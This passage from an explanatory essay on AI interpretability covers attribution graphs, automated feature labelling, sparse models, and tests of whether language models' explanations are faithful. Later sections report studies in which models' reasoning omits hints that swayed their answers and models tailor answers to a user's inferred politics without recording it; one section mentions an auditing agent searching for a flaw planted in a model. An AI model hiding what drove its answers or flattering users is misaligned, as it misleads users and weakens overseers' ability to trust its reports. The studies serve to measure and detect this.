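Step 6 addresses that objection. If the graph is right, suppressing the features for D as the first letter should weaken the features for "DAG" in the original model. Across the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues tested, such interventions generally had the predicted effects, with some deviations. This is a better check of faithfulness than most feature attribution receives.

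The computing required also limits the method most visibly in cross-layer transcoders. Since every layer's features write to all later layers, the number of connections between layers grows with the square of the number of layers. A model with 20 layers has 210 pairs (counting each layer with itself), and one with 60 layers has 1,830. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square. They trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest of their five models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. For the three larger models, their only tool that spans several layers is the crosscoder, which covers four selected layers and, like an autoencoder, rebuilds activations instead of predicting the MLPs' outputs.

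### Hours of human work

The acronym graph is readable only because the researchers simplified it. About a hundred features are active for each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so Anthropic built an interactive viewer to explore them.

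When Anthropic presented this work in March 2025, it said that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Its researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are from that quarter.

If "a few hours" means three, whether or not the attempt succeeds, one satisfactory graph takes an average of 12 hours of an expert's time, because only one attempt in four succeeds. A bank that wanted a graph for each of 10,000 applications a day would need 3,750 experts working eight-hour days, and three quarters of the graphs would be unsatisfactory. Each graph also explains only one token, and a chatbot's 200-word letter to a refused applicant contains more than 200 tokens, though few would be worth explaining.

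Nobody proposes using attribution graphs in this way, though a model developer might reasonably spend two days on one alarming answer, as an engineer would on a serious bug. Even so, these figures show that computing power limits who can train the transcoders and how large a model they can cover. Once the transcoders exist, the scarce resource is people who can read the graphs, and more processors don't speed up that reading.

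### Labels written by language models

Language models now do much of the naming of features because there are too many for people to name by hand. At one minute per feature, a person would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, to name the 12 million usable features from Claude 3 Sonnet.

McDougall and colleagues used a typical procedure. A language model receives some texts in which a feature was active and others in which it wasn't, and writes an explanation of the difference. It then uses the explanation to pick out the texts that activate the feature from a shuffled set. If it succeeds, the explanation gets a high score. Human raters helped evaluate the first Gemma Scope, but Google DeepMind relied on the automated score alone for the second.

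An inaccurate explanation of a feature can still get a high score. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". Suppose a collection of texts contains "stop" 5,000 times, and the feature is active 100 times. The explanation "stop" covers all 100, so its recall is 100%, but the feature is active in only 2% of the uses of "stop". Checking for this kind of error with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so the researchers instead used a cheaper program that explains features as short word patterns. On one feature, its explanation was right 97% of the time and covered 56% of the activations. On another, both figures were around 5%.

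*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a more basic problem. A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models, and one with random weights has learned nothing. Its activations still differ between a page about Lisbon and a page about violins because the text differs, and an autoencoder can detect that difference. A good label therefore shows that a feature corresponds to something in the text. To show that the model learned the concept and uses it, researchers have to intervene on the feature and observe the output. The comparison with random transformers resembles the test on randomised image networks that Guided Backpropagation failed, but here the problem may be the score rather than the method.

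Automation has made less progress with the rest of the work. Software can now group the features in an attribution graph by testing how each responds when one concept in the prompt changes, but its developers have tried it mainly on simple cases, such as naming the capital of a state. Anthropic went further in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), with an AI agent that investigates another model on its own and can both question it and inspect its learned features. The researchers had planted a hidden flaw in that model. The agent found the cause in 13% of its attempts, and its success rate rose to 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many attempts.

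Using an agent saves labour compared with a team of experts, since its attempts use only computing time. But the researchers could mark the agent's answers because they knew what they had planted. With an ordinary model, human labour moves from finding explanations to checking each of the agent's reports, including the wrong ones.

### Training a readable model instead

Because trained models are so hard to interpret, developers could try to train models that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A sparse autoencoder produces a sparse description of a model's activations without changing the model. Weight-sparse training instead forces nearly all of the connections between neurons to zero, so each neuron can influence only a few others. This makes it harder for the model to spread a concept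 over many neurons.

One of their test tasks is closing a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python, which accepts single or double quotation marks as long as both ends match. In the sparse model, they could follow the whole computation:

1. An early layer combines its inputs into one signal that a quotation mark is present and another for whether it is single or double.
2. At the end of the text, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
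3. Attention copies the second signal from there, and the model writes the matching mark.

The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything except this small circuit, but failed when they removed the circuit. Across such tasks, the circuits in sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. If an ordinary model cost $1 million to train, its sparse, readable counterpart would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Better hardware and training methods might reduce the difference, since today's processors are built for multiplying full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers also found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero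 weights, a tiny number by current standards.

The tradeoff is very different for a bank working with tables of applicants' data, where an interpretable model may lose no accuracy at all. Afroogh and colleagues' advice to prefer interpretable models is therefore easy to follow for a credit score but practically impossible for a chatbot. Sparse models are probably more realistic as objects of study. OpenAI's researchers have also begun training sparse models with links to the layers of an existing ordinary model, so that a change to a readable circuit in the sparse model carries over to the ordinary one.

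### Whether simpler methods do better

Critics of sparse autoencoders point out that methods that need much less computation often do the same jobs better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *AxBench*, using two Gemma 2 models, the autoencoders from Gemma Scope and two tasks for each of 500 concepts. In detection, a method has to recognise whether a text contains the concept. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently.

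The simplest competing method, difference in means, averages the model's activations over texts with the concept and subtracts the average over texts without it. This gives a direction for the concept in seconds from a few dozen examples. For steering, the comparison also included asking the model in the prompt.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
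| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |

A detection score of 0.70 means that a text with the concept gets a higher value than one without it 70% of the time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that spring. When it tried to detect harmful requests, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations did better than classifiers based on learned features. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

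Defenders have two replies. The first is that the comparison used the wrong features. *AxBench* chose each feature by its automatic label, which describes the texts that activate the feature, not its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the features activated by a concept are often not the ones that steer the output towards it. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods trained on labelled examples. This answers much of the criticism about steering, though tripling the score of 0.17 would still leave it well below prompting. It also confirms that automatic labels are a weak point.

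The other reply, made in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), is that detection and steering are the wrong uses for sparse autoencoders. Difference in means requires examples of a concept, so it can only find what somebody already suspects. If the bank's developer wonders whether the chatbot reacts to applicants' surnames, testing a few dozen letters with the names changed will answer the question with less work than any autoencoder. If the chatbot reacts to something nobody has thought of, there are no examples to average, but a list of active features might reveal it.

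This is the better defence, because it explains the poor results instead of disputing them. But it sets a harder test, since discoveries are useful only if they are true and somebody can act on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that a method may display a model's internal representations without guiding anyone's decisions. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, so a developer who finds a suspicious feature should check whether another autoencoder also learns it. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes some autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point, which lets other researchers make that check.

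McDougall and colleagues have also become less interested in new autoencoder designs since 2024 and more interested in using existing autoencoders to debug strange behaviour. In their list of open problems, they call for practical tasks on which researchers can compare autoencoders with simple baselines. The baseline for the surname question takes an afternoon and a few dozen letters.

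## Asking a language model to explain itself

If a chatbot refuses a loan, the applicant can ask it why and get an answer in plain language within seconds. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe such self-explanations as a promising alternative to feature attribution, which takes too much computation on the largest language models, and to analysis of a model's internals, which only specialists can follow. A 100-word explanation adds about 130 tokens to one run of the model, whereas sampling Shapley values for a long prompt takes 2,000 runs.

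### Reasoning, justification and narration

A model's explanation may be one of several kinds of text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because a language model generates each token from the earlier ones, but the model doesn't have to write down everything else that affected it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the original.

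A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such a text reflects introspection, because the model writes it the same way it writes any other text and has no access to how it reached its decision. The claim that it has no access is probably too strong, since attention lets the model draw on its activations from earlier tokens as well as on the words, though this doesn't guarantee that it will report those activations accurately.

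A language model can also put another method's results into prose, for instance by turning a table of SHAP scores into a letter. This is not self-explanation, and it saves no computing because the scores must still be calculated. If a separate network makes the credit decision and the language model receives only the word "refused", any reason it gives is a guess.

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

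Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question, then switches to D when a researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. The reasoning passes the test if it gives the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A purely chemical argument for D fails, because it leaves out the information that changed the model's answer.

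The faithfulness rate is

(cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning mentions it) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

If the hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 18 of those 30, the rate is 60%. The other 70 questions don't count. A high rate doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is complete, because the test covers only the one influence the researcher planted.

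*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations rarely mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so an explanation's length does not show that it is complete.

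### The measurements of 2026

Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

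DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's study. This is weak evidence of improvement, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model itself may have changed.

Models most often acknowledged hints that looked like cheating. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, compared with 53.9% of those that gave a professor's opinion and 35.5% of reminders that the model had supposedly given the same answer before. The last figure may be too low. Young also moved a wrong answer to first place without adding any text, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If they switch that often by chance, up to 186 of the 650 changes that followed a reminder were not caused by it, so there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases.

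Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models a question on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle refugees, along with clues about the user's outlook, such as her politics. The clues were either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and they arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as when a chatbot looks up a file. When an answer matched the user's outlook, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to her.

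All 15 models recorded tailoring their answers less often when they had to infer the outlook from raw material, or when the clue came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Each question had only two sides and about half the answers matched the outlook, so some probably matched by coincidence and involved no tailoring to record. The finding is still a problem for a bank, because its chatbot would look up many of its facts about an applicant.

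### What counts as mentioning the hint

The rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. The first method searched for set phrases. The second used the same search, then had three language models decide the unmatched cases by majority vote. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the cases.

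| Model | Phrase search | Search, then three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 in the middle column and seventh in the last. The methods disagree mainly because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Young compared the methods with one another but not with human readers, so it is unclear which is most accurate.

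Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords indicating what had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, only the reasoning contained such a keyword, and in another 11.8%, neither text did. GPT-OSS-120B's final answers contained none in 819 cases. Users who read only the final answer will therefore miss most of these influences.

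That doesn't mean the models were hiding them. The prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask for a justification. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can also appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint.

### Predicting the next decision

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores hints leaves researchers with no cases to examine. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict how the model will treat a similar case. If the chatbot blames a refusal on low income, the observer should expect it to be kinder to a similar applicant who earns more. Their measure is

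gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, meaning that the explanation removed 30% of the errors.

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from health and business data. Self-explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. The observers were five other language models, so the result doesn't show that people would benefit equally.

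In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They are probably right, because the gain fell in all five families. But even for the GPT-5 models, where the drop was largest, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so about nine tenths of the benefit came from what another good model could work out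 from the case and the answer.

### What readers gain

An advantage of self-explanations over bar charts is that the reader can ask follow-up questions. The German cardiologist who didn't know what a SHAP value was could have asked, and the refused applicant could ask why the bank approved her sister. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model can adjust its terms and level of detail to the reader. But each reply is another self-explanation and may be no more faithful than the last.

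There is some evidence that self-explanations help people understand a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants already knew its answer to a related question. For example, they might know its answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and have to predict its answer for a sports car. They predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation, but how much it helped depended strongly on how the new question differed from the old one. When language models made the predictions instead, justifications written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

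Palod and colleagues studied whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them science and mathematics problems that few of them could solve, taken from a competitive Indian entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The column for wrong answers below is calculated from the other two.

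| What participants saw | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Justification | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Justifications made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, but the increase was larger for correct answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and justifications increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their figures don't support this, because false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise from 53% to 58% in the share of wrong answers accepted could easily be chance.

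Arguments for and against the answer look more promising, because participants who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. This fits a proposal by Herrewijnen and colleagues to treat self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh, not as accounts of what the model did. A doctor could read the evidence for and against each diagnosis and then decide herself. Such a text can be useful even if it contains no reliable information about the model, but in that case it doesn't explain the model.

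Fluent arguments also affect people's judgment on questions they can answer without help. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions are. The ratings changed when people also saw a model's argument for or against an answer.

### Putting another method's scores into words

A narrator avoids some of these problems because there is something to compare its text with. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of hypertension. The accompanying text attributes this to the patient's high cholesterol, family history, age and weight, and notes that her blood pressure is still normal. A doctor can read this text much faster than a table of scores.

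The example also shows how narration can mislead, because a doctor could read the text as explaining what will cause the disease. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that narrators may over-interpret scores, leave some out or invent causes. They recommend restrictive prompts, fixed output formats and verification of the text.

Part of that verification is easy to automate. If the refused applicant's scores are −0.09 for income and +0.02 for years in her current job, a program can reject a letter that gives her job history as the reason. A letter that gives "unstable income" as the reason is harder to check, because income is the right feature but the scores don't measure its stability.

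### The cost of checking

A language model needs little computing to explain itself, but checking its explanations takes more. Young's hint test took 3,486 runs per model, and Mayne and colleagues needed 70,000 predictions per model. A bank could afford either test, particularly as it would have to repeat the test only when it changed the model. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on all 10,276 cases in Young's study cost $48.99, about half a cent each.

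But these tests measure how faithful a model's explanations are on average. If 7% of the bank's explanations were badly misleading, the bank would send 700 misleading letters in every 10,000 without knowing which ones they were.

To check a particular letter, the bank needs a claim it can test, such as "You would have got the loan with $200 more income." It can change the income and run the chatbot again. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model's output can vary between identical runs and even change when someone removes a comma, so the bank should repeat the test several times. At ten one-second runs per letter, checking 10,000 letters would take 28 hours on one machine. Sampling Shapley values with 2,000 runs per letter would take 231 days.

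So self-explanations can save a great deal of computing even when the bank checks them, provided that it makes the chatbot give testable reasons. If a letter gives the applicant's "overall financial profile" as the reason, the bank has no single fact it can change to test that reason. It would have to use feature attribution, an analysis of the model's internals or an expert's judgment instead, and would lose the savings that the self-explanation was supposed to bring.
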